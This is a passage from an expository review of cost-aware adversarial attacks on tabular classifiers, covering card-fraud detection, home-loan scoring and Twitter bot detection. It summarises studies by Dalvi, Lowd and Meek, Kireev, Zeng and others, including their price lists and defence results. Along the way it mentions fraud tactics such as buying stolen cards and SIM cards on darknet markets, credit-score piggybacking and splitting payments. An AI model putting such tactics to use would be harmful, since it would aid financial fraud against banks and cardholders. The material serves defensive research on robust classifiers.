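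In this example, a fraud detector checks a $100 payment on a card that has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including this payment. The detector uses six features: the amount, the card's spending in the past hour, the number of payments on it in the past 24 hours, the amount relative to the card's weekly average, the card network (such as Visa) and the country of the internet connection. The points in the last column are costs that Melo and colleagues set after interviewing fraud experts, on a scale where making every change to the maximum totals 100 points.

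| Action | Features that change | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the amount | Amount, hourly spending (now $1,150), relative amount | 3 | At most 26 |
| Use another card of the same kind | Hourly spending, number of payments (now 1), relative amount | 3 | 33 |
| Use a card from another network | The same three and the card network | 4 | 49 |
| Connect through another country | Country | 1 | 4 |

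Counting changed features treats halving the amount and obtaining another stolen card as equally difficult. The count can also understate the attacker's effort. To raise the number of payments in the past 24 hours from 5 to 12, an attacker changes one column but has to arrange seven more payments within that period. Melo and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's actions in points, regardless of how many columns change. They describe the points, which are not dollar amounts, as illustrative.

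A fraudster may not even know the computed features. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides a payment's features into three groups: those the attacker controls, such as the amount; those the attacker knows but can't change, such as the card number; and those the attacker doesn't know, such as the card's past payments. Learning the unknown features might require malware on the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing a card.

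Lunghi and colleagues treat the card's features as fixed, while Melo and colleagues let the fraudster switch cards. Both assumptions are reasonable, because a fraudster can't alter a given card but may have several to choose from. Lunghi and colleagues also point out that a fraudster can choose the amount and other details freely, without starting from an existing payment. In that case, the perturbation is undefined because there is no original record.

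### How much the rules change the result

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested on four public datasets how much a model's measured robustness depends on the rules the attacker has to follow.

| Dataset | Records | Features before and after encoding | Fraud or default | Validity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card payments) | 284,807 | 30, 30 | 0.17% | None, because the features are anonymised |
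| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 392, 537 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
| LCLD (Lending Club loans) | 1,340,968 | 63, 188 | 20.0% | Correct instalment, no more open accounts than total accounts, valid loan term |
| Sparkov (simulated payments) | 1,296,675 | 11, 75 | 0.6% | Valid categories, realistic amounts and locations |

The experiments used a tenth of each dataset, with a fifth of that held out for testing. The models were a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the predictions of these two and a logistic regression. The main attack, CAPGD, is a version of PGD for tabular data and needs a model with gradients, so the central comparison uses the neural network. Its L∞ budget was 0.1 after standardisation. For the bank whose customers' incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, an attacker could misstate income by up to $3,000.

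Zeng and colleagues ran the attack under four protocols:

1. The attack ignores all the rules.
2. The attack ignores the rules, and a filter then rejects invalid records.
3. The attack repairs the record after every step.
4. The attack also uses a mask, which freezes the features an attacker can't control.

On LCLD, the mask lets a borrower change self-reported fields, such as income and the loan's purpose, but not credit-bureau records or the lender's internal scores. The repair recalculates the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term. For a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1 percent a month, the instalment is $332.14. If the attacker lowers the loan to $9,000, the repair changes the instalment to $298.93.

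The table shows averages over three runs for the undefended neural network. The score is PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks the fraudulent or defaulting cases above the others. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing gets a score close to the share of such cases in the data. A valid flip is a changed decision on a record that obeys all the rules.

| Protocol | LCLD: score | LCLD: valid flips | IEEE-CIS: score | IEEE-CIS: valid flips | Sparkov: score | Sparkov: valid flips |
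|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| No rules | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Filter afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 | 0 |
| Repair | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
| Repair and mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

The network looks almost perfectly safe on LCLD with the filter, but the same attack with the same budget produces 2,832 valid flips among about 26,800 test records when it uses repairs and a mask. The filtered result shows only that an attack that ignores the rules usually breaks them. As expected, the filter made no difference on CCFD, which has no rules to break. However, the CCFD test set contains only about ten frauds, so its scores vary a lot between runs.

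The mask increased the number of valid flips on LCLD, even though it takes options away from the attacker. With repairs alone, the attack flipped about 2,830 decisions, and 73 percent of those records were valid. With the mask, it flipped about the same number, and all of them were valid. The frozen features probably included some whose rules the repair did not enforce, such as the numbers of accounts. Freezing them did not reduce the number of flips, because the features a borrower controls were enough to fool the model.

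On IEEE-CIS, the mask cut the total number of flips from about 200 to 4. Zeng and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how much the features an attacker can change overlap with the features the model relies on. In the extreme case, a defender could train a model only on features that attackers can't change.

The IEEE-CIS result may be too reassuring. Zeng and colleagues' mask, which they call conservative, freezes features whose meaning they don't know. If some of those features summarise a card's history, a fraudster could change them by switching cards, as in Melo and colleagues' study. The repair also always restores the original category, because a budget of 0.1 is too small to switch a one-hot category. The attacker can therefore never switch to another type of card, though fraudsters do this all the time.

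The LCLD result could overstate the threat. Zeng and colleagues count both approving a future defaulter and rejecting a reliable borrower as flips, but an attacker wants only the first. Their listed rules also require a valid category for the loan's term but not for its purpose, so some records counted as valid may describe a loan that is 90 percent for a car and 10 percent for a wedding.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the three models using Square Attack, a black-box method that works on all of them. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored highest with no rules (0.109, against 0.037 for XGBoost), but XGBoost scored highest after filtering (0.548, against 0.432). They take this as evidence that the protocol can change which model looks best. However, the neural network's filtered scores are almost identical to its scores without an attack. The software probably restores the original record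 whenever the filter rejects an altered one. Otherwise, the CAPGD test on IEEE-CIS would have had nothing to score, because no altered record was valid. The filtered ranking may therefore mostly show which model works best without an attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with repairs or a mask, so the comparison does not show which model best resists a realistic attacker.

Adversarial training worked best of the neural network's defences on the three datasets with rules. Under the strictest protocol, it raised the score from 0.105 to 0.316 on LCLD, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Clipping numbers more than three standard deviations from the mean did not help on any of the three, which is unsurprising because the attack moves each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and rarely creates extreme values.

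The mask makes the attacker more realistic, but the budget still allows the same standardised change in every unfrozen numeric feature, whatever that change would cost. Zeng and colleagues call this a stress test rather than a complete model of the attacker's costs, and they suggest that future work use budgets based on money and profit.

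## How can the cost of an attack be expressed in money?

A budget in money limits what an attacker spends, regardless of how much the values in the record change. The idea predates research on adversarial images and goes back to spam filter studies from 2004 and 2005, which described attackers who compare the price of getting past a filter with what they would earn.

### Spammers with a price list

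Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary has an email $x$ that the filter blocks and considers changing it to $x'$. Changing feature $i$ costs $W_i$, and the costs add up:

$$W(x, x') = \sum_i W_i(x_i, x'_i).$$

The adversary gains $\Delta U_A$ if the email gets through. They look for the cheapest change that achieves this and make it only if its cost, $W(x, x')$, is less than $\Delta U_A$.

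The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up one contribution per feature and blocks emails with a high total. Suppose the spammer needs to lower the total by 5. Two possible changes each lower it by 3 and cost 4, and a third lowers it by 5 and costs 7. The first two lower the total more per unit of cost, but the spammer would need both, for 8, so the third is cheapest. Finding the cheapest set of changes is hard with thousands of features, and Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates the answer as closely as the user wants.

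In tests by Dalvi and colleagues, getting one spam email through was worth 20 units to the spammer. Depending on the version of the test, the spammer paid 1 unit to add a word, 1 unit to replace a word with a synonym, or 0.1 units to add a character. The spammer could therefore afford to add or replace 20 words, or to add 200 characters. Dalvi and colleagues chose these prices for the test and did not measure them. On one dataset, 20 words were enough to get all 481 spam emails past the ordinary filter.

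Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both players knew each other's costs exactly. They thought this unlikely in practice, but plausible that each side could make a rough guess.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their spammer can only send test emails and see which ones the filter blocks. The cost of an email $x$ is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i \, |x_i - x_i^a|,$$

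where $x^a$ is the email the spammer would most like to send and $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The spammer wants the cheapest email that gets through. The price can include lost sales as well as expenses: removing the product's name would presumably cost more than removing most other words.

With this cost, the cheapest way past a linear classifier with continuous features is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of influence to price, $|w_i|/a_i$. Suppose an applicant must raise a linear score by 0.10. One feature adds 0.02 per unit at $5 a unit, and another adds 0.01 per unit at $1 a unit. Five units of the first would cost $25, ten units of the second would cost $10, and any mixture would cost more than $10. LowProFool's weighted L2 norm instead favours spreading the changes over several features, because many small changes have a smaller L2 norm than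 one large change with the same total. Spreading the changes saves no money unless the seller offers a discount for buying several features together.

### What image research replaced

Kireev and colleagues say that after the discovery of adversarial examples for images, researchers largely replaced attack costs with Lp norms and other mathematical distances. If every $a_i$ equals 1, Lowd and Meek's cost is the L1 norm, so using that norm amounts to assuming that one unit of change costs the same for every feature. This assumption is harmless for pixels, since somebody who can edit an image file can change one pixel as easily as another.

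Image research also stopped comparing the cost of an attack with the attacker's earnings. Dalvi's spammer gives up if the cheapest successful change costs more than 20 units. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε has the same budget for every picture, regardless of what fooling the classifier is worth. Fooling a classifier of cats and dogs has no obvious payoff on which to base the budget, but a fraudster has an obvious reason to spend more on disguising a $2,000 payment than a $20 one.

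### Tree models and the total bill

Researchers working on decision trees brought back unequal costs. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, describe an attacker by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule names a feature, the values to which the rule applies, the range of changes it permits and its cost. The attacker can apply rules in any order, and repeat them, until the budget runs out. These are four of the six rules for a table of US census records:

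| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Someone divorced or separated claims never to have married | 1 |
| Lower the education level by one step | 20 |
| Add up to $2,000 to capital gains | 50 |
| Add up to four hours to the working week | 100 |

The largest budget was 120 units, which allows, for example, $4,000 of extra capital gains and one step down in education. Each use of a rule has a fixed cost, so adding $1 of capital gains uses as many units as adding $2,000, and adding $2,001 uses twice as many. Calzavara and colleagues chose which features to attack after studying each feature's importance and distribution. The units have no exchange rate with money. For a table of credit card customers, they assigned the same cost to shortening a payment delay by one month and raising the customer's credit by 20,000 Taiwan dollars.

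*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses rough categories instead. An expert rates the cost of increasing each feature, and separately the cost of decreasing it, as negligible, low, medium or high. Registering a new domain name usually costs a phisher less than renting a server, so increasing the number of domains might be rated low and increasing the number of server IP addresses medium. The rating can also reflect harm to the attack itself. For instance, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency would lose its income if it removed the mining code.

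Each category then sets how far a feature can move, as a share of its maximum value, with wider limits for cheaper changes. During training, these limits apply to each feature independently. Chen and colleagues add up the costs only in the attack they use to evaluate the trained model. That attack sets the cost per unit of change in inverse proportion to the width of the limits, so using the whole allowance costs the same for every feature. Using the whole allowance on ten features therefore costs ten times as much as using it on one, but training treats both as equally possible.

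Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits on each feature can't represent the total cost of an attack. Their price list for home-loan applications includes thirteen features that cost $100 each to change, four that cost $10, five that cost $0.10, and income, which costs $1 for every dollar added. A limit of $100 per feature lets an attacker spend $1,440.50 by changing all 23. To keep the total at $100, an evaluator could allow $4.35 per feature, but that rules out changing even one $10 feature, even though an attacker with $100 can afford to change all four.

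Separate limits for each feature make trees easier to train, because the algorithm can examine one feature at a time, but trees can also be trained with a single budget. Kireev and colleagues list TREANT among the methods with separate limits, although its budget covers all the rules together and its training algorithm keeps a running total of what the attacker has spent on each record.

### Cost, gain and utility

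Kireev and colleagues define a cost function $c(x, x')$, the amount an attacker must spend to turn record $x$ into record $x'$. It is zero only if nothing changes. In their experiments it is a sum over features:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i).$$

The *gain* $g(x')$ is what the attacker receives if the altered record succeeds, such as the amount of a fraudulent payment. The *utility* is what remains after costs:

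$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x').$$

From these they build two attackers. A *cost-bounded* attacker has the same budget for every record and accepts any successful change with $c(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. A *utility-bounded* attacker insists on a minimum profit τ and accepts any successful change with $g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau$. If the attacker can't alter the gain, this second condition is the same as

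$$c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau,$$

which gives every record its own budget. The table compares a fraudster who will spend up to $10 on any payment with one who wants a profit of at least $50.

| Payment | Cost-bounded, ε = $10 | Utility-bounded, τ = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | spends up to $10 | does not attack |
| $200 | spends up to $10 | spends up to $150 |
| $2,000 | spends up to $10 | spends up to $1,950 |

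The cost-bounded fraudster may spend $10 to steal $5, and gives up on a $2,000 payment if it requires a card that costs $20. This model suits an attacker with very little cash, but otherwise the utility-bounded attacker is closer to Dalvi's spammer. Kireev and colleagues also describe an attacker who maximises profit within a fixed budget. In preliminary tests, the results hardly differed from those for the cost-bounded attacker.

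Cost and lost gain are easy to confuse. A fraudster who lowers a payment from $2,000 to $1,000 to avoid suspicion spends nothing but takes $1,000 less. Lowd and Meek would include that loss in the cost, while the newer framework subtracts it from the gain. Either is fine as long as the evaluator doesn't count it twice. Kireev and colleagues mostly avoid the issue by assuming that the fraudster can't change the amount. In one additional experiment the fraudster can, but each $1 increase costs $1, so a larger payment brings no extra profit. This is an odd assumption, because the fraudster is spending other people's money.

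The subtraction also requires gain and cost to be in the same units. For a dataset of Twitter accounts, where the attacker wants a bot to pass as a human, Kireev and colleagues measure gain in followers and cost in dollars. Subtracting cost from gain implicitly values each follower at $1.

Research on *strategic classification* uses similar cost functions for people who adapt to a classifier but aren't necessarily attackers, such as applicants who improve their records to get a loan. According to Kireev and colleagues, most of this work limits the gain to +1 or −1, depending on the decision. Moving from rejection to approval is then worth 2 to everybody, and a person makes any change that costs less than 2. This can predict who will change their record, but it assigns the same gain to a $500 loan as to a $500,000 loan. The costs can't be converted to dollars until someone decides how much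 an approval is worth. Kireev and colleagues mention one exception, by Sundaram and colleagues, which allows other gains but focuses on mathematical guarantees for linear classifiers.

### A phone, an email address and a card

For card payments, Kireev and colleagues estimate the cost of changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the card type at $20. A fraudster might be able to fool the classifier either by changing both the device type and the email domain or by changing only the card type.

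| Change | Encoded positions that change | L2 length | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type and email domain | 4 | 2 | $0.30 |
| Card type | 2 | 1.41 | $20 |

An attack that minimises L2 length would select the card, which costs 67 times as much as the alternative. L0 and L1 rank the two options in the same order as L2, and L∞ is 1 for both.

The L1 norm can reproduce these prices if the evaluator rescales the columns with constants taken from the price list, since the data could not supply them. Switching a category changes two positions, so the evaluator multiplies each column by half the price of a switch, which is 0.05 for the device columns, 0.10 for the email columns and 10 for the card columns. The L1 norms of the three switches are then 0.10, 0.20 and 20, their prices in dollars. The L2 norm would not add the prices correctly. Even with constants that gave each switch its own price,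 switching the device and the email domain together would come to $0.22 instead of $0.30.

The list has one price per feature, so changing the card type costs the fraudster $20 regardless of the original and new types. The cost function could represent a separate price for changing each type to each other type, but nobody knows those prices.

### A borrowed credit history

The home-loan data include scores from outside credit-scoring agencies, on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant can't edit such a score but may be able to raise it by *piggybacking*, which means paying someone with a good credit history to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that the other person has a perfect score of 1 and that each arrangement moves the applicant's score halfway towards it:

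$$x' = \frac{x + 1}{2}.$$

Every arrangement halves the distance to a perfect score. The number of arrangements needed to get from $x$ to $x'$ is therefore the number of halvings, and if each costs $C$, the total is

$$c(x, x') = C \log_2 \frac{1 - x}{1 - x'}.$$

They set $C$ at $10,000.

| Score | Increase | Arrangements | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | $10,000 |
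| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.32 | $3,219 |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.45 | 3.32 | $33,219 |

Raising the score from 0.50 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large. Multiplying the column by a constant can't correct this, because it scales both increases equally. But the evaluator can replace each score $x$ with $\log_2(1 - x)$, which turns 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95 into −1, −2, −3.32 and −4.32. Every step of 1 on the new scale costs $10,000, so an ordinary norm can measure the cost.

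The fractions are a simplification, since nobody can buy a third of an arrangement. An applicant who needs a score of 0.60 has to pay the full $10,000 and ends up with 0.75. Kireev and colleagues say the model isn't fully realistic, because they can't know how the agencies calculate their scores. Piggybacking is a real practice, but the halving and the $10,000 are assumptions.

### Where the prices come from

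The prices have very different origins, even though they look equally precise in a table. Kireev and colleagues describe their scenarios as hypothetical and explain most of the prices in a sentence or two each.

| Change | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | Low effort with the right software |
| Email domain | $0.20 | More time and effort than changing the device |
| Phone number | $10 | Price of a SIM card on US darknet markets |
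| Card type | $20 | Approximate price of a card on US darknet markets |
| Income | $1 per dollar added | Assumption, to show how the method treats numbers |
| Car ownership | $100 | Temporary transfer to the applicant |
| Education | $1,000 | Example figure for something like a fake diploma |
| Credit score | $10,000 per arrangement | Example figure |

Kireev and colleagues attribute only the SIM card and payment card prices directly to a market, and they don't name the marketplaces or say how many listings they looked at. Their prices for Twitter accounts are estimates of what accounts with different characteristics cost on such markets: $2 to change how much an account has tweeted or replied, and 2.5 cents to change its likes or retweets per tweet. Their other prices are judgements about effort or round numbers for illustration. This is still more than Dalvi and colleagues or Calzavara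 and colleagues offer, since both groups use invented units. Melo and colleagues did at least base their points for card fraud on interviews with experts.

Kireev and colleagues expect attackers to know their own costs and gains out of practical necessity, while defenders have to estimate them from knowledge of the field.

How accurate a cost estimate needs to be depends on the attacker's gain. If a card costs $40 instead of $20, the profit on a $2,000 payment falls from $1,980 to $1,960, and the fraudster will go ahead either way. On a $30 payment, the same error turns a $10 profit into a $10 loss. A defender who mainly worries about large payments therefore needs only a rough price for cards. For home loans, where the gain is the whole loan, even the $10,000 for piggybacking may be small by comparison.

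The gains are estimates too. A fraudster who buys goods with a stolen card and resells them at half price gains only half the payment. A borrower gains the full amount of a loan only if they intend never to repay it.

### One-off costs and repeated use

Some purchases last for more than one attack. Suppose that software for disguising a device costs $50 once, and that every payment also needs a new email address for $0.20. If $F$ is the one-off cost and $v$ the cost per payment, the average over $n$ payments is

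$$\frac{F}{n} + v.$$

The first payment costs $50.20. After 500 payments, the average cost per payment is $0.30, which equals the cost of changing both features in Kireev and colleagues' list. Their $0.10 for the device is therefore reasonable for a professional who already has the software, but far too low for a first-time attacker.

The cost function can also overstate what an attacker spends, because it prices each record separately and counts the full amount every time something is reused. A card that costs $20 and survives ten payments costs $2 per payment, but the function counts $20 for each. Similarly, a raised credit score could help with several loan applications, and a forged diploma can be used repeatedly.

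Attackers can also divide one crime into several records. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which shares its title with the earlier *Adversarial Classification*, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction is likely to attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. If ten payments of $200 replace one of $2,000 and each requires a new $20 card, the profit is $1,800. If one card is enough for all ten, the profit is $1,980. A model that processes one record at a time can't distinguish these cases without information about what the fraudster has already bought.

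### Queries, labour and falling prices

None of these price lists includes the cost of finding out what works. Lowd and Meek counted the test emails their method needed, but didn't add them to the cost. They trained spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who disguised a message by adding or obscuring words, at a cost of 1 per word. The table shows the medians for a naive Bayes filter.

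| Words the spammer can try | Words changed | Test emails |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 |

With the larger vocabulary, the attacker changes eleven fewer words but needs 236,000 more test emails. On these figures, the larger vocabulary is worthwhile only if avoiding one word change is worth more than about 21,000 test emails. By the stated measure of cost, which ignores test emails, the larger vocabulary is better.

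The card example has the same omission. The search algorithm that Kireev and colleagues use needs thousands of scores from the model to produce one adversarial example, which are all treated as free. At one cent each, 1,000 scores would cost $10, 33 times the price of changing the device and the email domain. If the fraudster can get a score only by attempting a real payment, they have to buy a different type of card before knowing whether it will help. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that request limits, slow responses and detection systems may restrict how often an attacker can query a model. A fraudster who has a good copy of the model avoids most of these costs and restrictions.

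Labour costs depend on who does the work. Kireev and colleagues note that registering a new email address typically can't be automated. At $12 an hour, their $0.20 per address pays for one minute of work. If someone automates it, the software is a one-off expense and each address costs almost nothing.

Market prices also change. The paper appeared in 2022, and its prices of $10 for a SIM card and $20 for a payment card date from when it was written. Suppose a bank prepares for fraudsters who spend up to $10 per payment. They can't afford a new card at $20. If the price drops to $8, they can change the card type, although neither the classifier nor their budget has changed.

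### Is a lower bound enough?

Kireev and colleagues respond to doubts about their prices by arguing that the defender needs only a lower bound on the costs. If the system is robust against an attacker who pays the estimated prices, it is also robust against one who faces higher prices.

The logic is sound. Let $\hat{c}$ be the defender's estimate and $c$ the true cost, with $\hat{c}(x, x') \le c(x, x')$ for every possible change. Any record that the attacker can really afford then also looks affordable to the defender:

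$$\{x' : c(x, x') \le \varepsilon\} \subseteq \{x' : \hat{c}(x, x') \le \varepsilon\}.$$

If no attack in the larger set fools the classifier, none in the smaller set will, so several of the simplifications in the price lists are safe. Leaving out the cost of queries makes attacks look cheaper than they are, as does letting the attacker buy a third of a piggybacking arrangement. The $100 price for transferring a house to the applicant, the same as for a car, is probably too low as well. Counting the whole payment as the gain is also cautious, because a defender against a utility-bounded attacker needs an upper bound on the gain.

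But the estimate has to be low for every change an attacker might make, and some of the listed prices are almost certainly too high. The list gives a cost of $6,000 for adding $6,000 to an applicant's income and $1,000 for changing marital status. Both changes are nearly free if the applicant only has to give false answers on a form that nobody checks.

Adding up prices by feature can also overstate the cost. The home-loan data have four yes/no features for whether the applicant's registered address is in a different region or city from their home or workplace, one for each combination. Each costs $100 to change. If an applicant lives and works in the same city but has a registered address in another region, re-registering at their home address changes all four features, so this single action is priced at $400.

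A similar problem arises when an indirect change costs less than a direct one. If switching from one type of card to another costs $30, but an attacker can switch through an intermediate type in two steps of $10 each, the change really costs $20. Dalvi and colleagues ruled this out by requiring that a direct change never cost more than an indirect one. The price lists with one figure per feature meet this requirement, but a more detailed list might not.

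The most serious overestimates are for features that have no price on the list. For card payments, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change only the three features for which they could describe a method and estimate a price, which amounts to treating every other feature as infinitely expensive to change. Some of those features may be impossible for an attacker to change, but the lack of an estimate is no evidence of that. Buying another card, for example, could also change features that summarise the card's history, as in Melo and colleagues' study.

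A lower bound on prices also helps only if the defender has an upper bound on the attacker's budget. Kireev and colleagues report that an attacker with a $1,000 budget made large profits against a model trained for a $10 budget. They say the main limitation of their work is that the defender must estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains, and must know whether the attacker is cost-bounded or utility-bounded. Meeting these requirements is much harder than finding a lower bound on prices.

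To be safe, the defender could set every price very low, even at zero, which is a lower bound on any price. But a classifier that is robust to free changes can't use any feature the attacker controls. When Kireev and colleagues blanked out those features in the home-loan data, accuracy fell from 68.0 to 55.6 percent, and random guessing would get about 50. For card payments, it fell from 75.5 to 68.5 percent. A bank that could show that a new card costs an attacker at least $20 might keep some of that accuracy, so it has a financial reason to find out the price.

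## What do experiments with priced attacks show?

Few experiments put a price on each change an attacker makes. Dyrmishi and colleagues judge attacks by eight practical criteria, none of which is monetary cost. Even attacks described as cost-aware may not measure cost in money. *CaFA* (2025), for example, measures it by the largest standardised change and by the number of features changed, which averaged 15 to 30 percent of the total. Kireev and colleagues priced changes in dollars and tested their price lists on payments, home loans and Twitter accounts.

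### The greedy search

Kireev and colleagues treat every record an attacker could submit as a node in a graph. An edge joins two records that differ in one feature, and its length is the price of that change. An attack is then a path from the original record to one the classifier accepts. The full graph can be enormous, so the search builds only the part it visits:

1. Start at the original record.
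2. List every record that is one change away, leaving out any whose total cost would exceed the budget.
3. For each of these, divide the rise in the classifier's score by the price of the change.
4. Move to the record with the highest ratio, and repeat until the decision flips.

If $f$ is the score for the decision the attacker wants, the ratio for moving from record $v$ to record $t$ is

$$\frac{f(t) - f(v)}{c(v, t)}.$$

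Suppose a fraudulent payment has a score of 0.30 for "honest" and needs more than 0.50 to pass. The fraudster can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20.

| Step | Possible change | New score | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device type | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| | Email domain | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| | Card type | 0.56 | 0.013 |
| 2, with the new email domain | Device type | 0.51 | 0.90 |
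| | Card type | 0.64 | 0.011 |

The search changes the email domain, then the device, and succeeds for $0.30. It tests only a fixed grid of values for numerical features, so it can miss a cheaper attack that uses a value between them.

The search can also choose a needlessly expensive change, because it counts increases in the score beyond what the attacker needs. Suppose a payment already scores 0.499. A new device costs $0.10 and would raise the score to 0.501, which is enough, for a gain of 0.02 per dollar. A new card costs $20 and would raise the score to 0.999, for a gain of 0.025 per dollar. The search picks the card because its gain per dollar is higher, so the attacker spends 200 times as much as necessary.

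To see how often this happens, Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with a slower one that is guaranteed to find the cheapest successful attack. On the payment data, the greedy search's attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, but the median ratio was 1, so at least half of them were as cheap as possible. A few cost more than 100 times the minimum. The greedy search also succeeded more often, and found cheaper attacks, than a version of PGD that they had adapted to use prices.

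### What thirty cents buys

The experiments used three datasets:

- TwitterBot describes about 3,400 Twitter accounts, and the attacker wants a bot to pass as a human.
- IEEE-CIS contains about 600,000 online payments, of which the attacker can change the three features in the example above.
- Home Credit contains 300,000 home-loan applications, and the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features.

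The attacks targeted logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models, counting only records that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Cost must not exceed gain | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
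| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

The IEEE-CIS budgets are misleading. A card costs $20, so a fraudster with $10 can make only the other two changes, which cost $0.30 together. The 45 percent success rate at that budget therefore costs at most $0.30 per payment. All three changes cost $20.30, so a $30 budget already covers everything.

The success rate with no limit should therefore equal the rate at $30. When Kireev and colleagues let the search keep 10 or 100 candidate records at each step instead of one, the two rates were equal, at about 56 percent. With one candidate, the rate rose from 57 percent at $30 to 68 percent with no limit. The larger budget can't explain that rise, and the 68 percent is probably the less reliable figure.

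On TwitterBot, requiring the attack to break even reduced the success rate from 87 to 22 percent. At a gain of $1 per follower, most bots had too few followers to justify the cost. The success rate would change with the value assigned to each follower.

Attack success also differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. Attacks on TabNet succeeded for nearly every IEEE-CIS payment in the test data, while the success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. However, logistic regression was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of only 62 percent.

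### How much an attack earns

On IEEE-CIS, the average profit from a successful fixed-budget attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model, and was highest against TabNet. The attacker never needs to spend more than $20.30, so the $125 mostly reflects the size of the payments.

On Home Credit, attackers with budgets of up to $10,000 made an average profit of between $400,000 and $600,000. Their costs were therefore at most 2.5 percent of the profit, and the average profit was close to the average loan size.

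Even when a borrower never repays, the lender can often recover money by selling the home, so counting the whole loan as the attacker's gain overstates it. If the lender recovers 90 percent of a $500,000 loan, the attacker gains $50,000, and one $10,000 piggybacking arrangement costs a fifth of the gain instead of a fiftieth. An applicant who lies about income but intends to repay gains even less, perhaps only the use of a loan they could not have obtained honestly. The Home Credit profits are therefore an upper limit on what a thief could gain, not an estimate of what a typical dishonest applicant earns.

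### Removing the features an attacker can change

The simplest defence is to blank out every feature on the price list. This lowers accuracy, as already seen for payments and home loans. The table adds TwitterBot, and its last column shows the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remains after blanking.

| Dataset | All features | Changeable features removed | Guessing | Advantage kept |
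|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% | 99% |
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% | 73% |
| Home Credit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% | 31% |

On TwitterBot, the changeable features added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy but let most bots evade detection, so a defender should remove them. Kireev and colleagues tested no other defence on that dataset.

For the other two datasets, these figures are the minimum accuracy for a useful defence. A defended payment model with an accuracy below 68.5 percent is worse than a model that ignores the device, email domain and card type, which is also immune to the priced attacks. Studies of adversarial training that omit this comparison can make a poor defence look useful.

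### Training against a budget or a profit

Kireev and colleagues then tried adversarial training on the payment and home-loan data. The greedy search is too slow to run on every training record, so they used a faster gradient attack that allows fractional changes, such as half a new card for $10. They trained some models against an attacker with a fixed budget (cost-bounded) and others against an attacker who wants a minimum profit τ (utility-bounded).

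Each defence mostly worked against the kind of attacker it was designed for. Models trained against attackers with a fixed budget generally allowed profitable attacks only when the attacker spent more than that budget. On IEEE-CIS, models trained against attackers who required a minimum profit were vulnerable only to attackers who would accept a smaller one.

The results varied more when the defender had assumed the wrong type of attacker. On Home Credit, training against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection from profit-seeking ones. When the budget assumed in training was $4,000, the profit-seeking attackers' average profit was higher than against the undefended model.

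The protection was weak because the loans are so large. An attacker who only wants to break even on a $500,000 loan can spend $500,000, enough for 50 piggybacking arrangements, so preparing the model for $4,000 of changes does little. Training with τ set at $400,000 instead prepares it for $100,000 of changes to that loan and none to a $300,000 loan, which an attacker seeking a $400,000 profit would ignore.

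Training against a profit-seeker also helped against attackers with a fixed budget. On Home Credit, even a model trained with τ at $1 million reduced the attack success rate by 40 percent without losing accuracy. Against these attackers, training against a fixed budget worked better when the attacker had little to spend, but training against a profit-seeker worked better at the largest budgets. Against profit-seekers, training against a profit-seeker was consistently better. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend this training when the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal.

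This recommendation is based on two datasets, and the clearest evidence comes from Home Credit, where the gains are inflated. It also assumes that attackers can't change their gain. When Kireev and colleagues let fraudsters alter the payment amount, training against profit-seeking attackers still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably improved protection.

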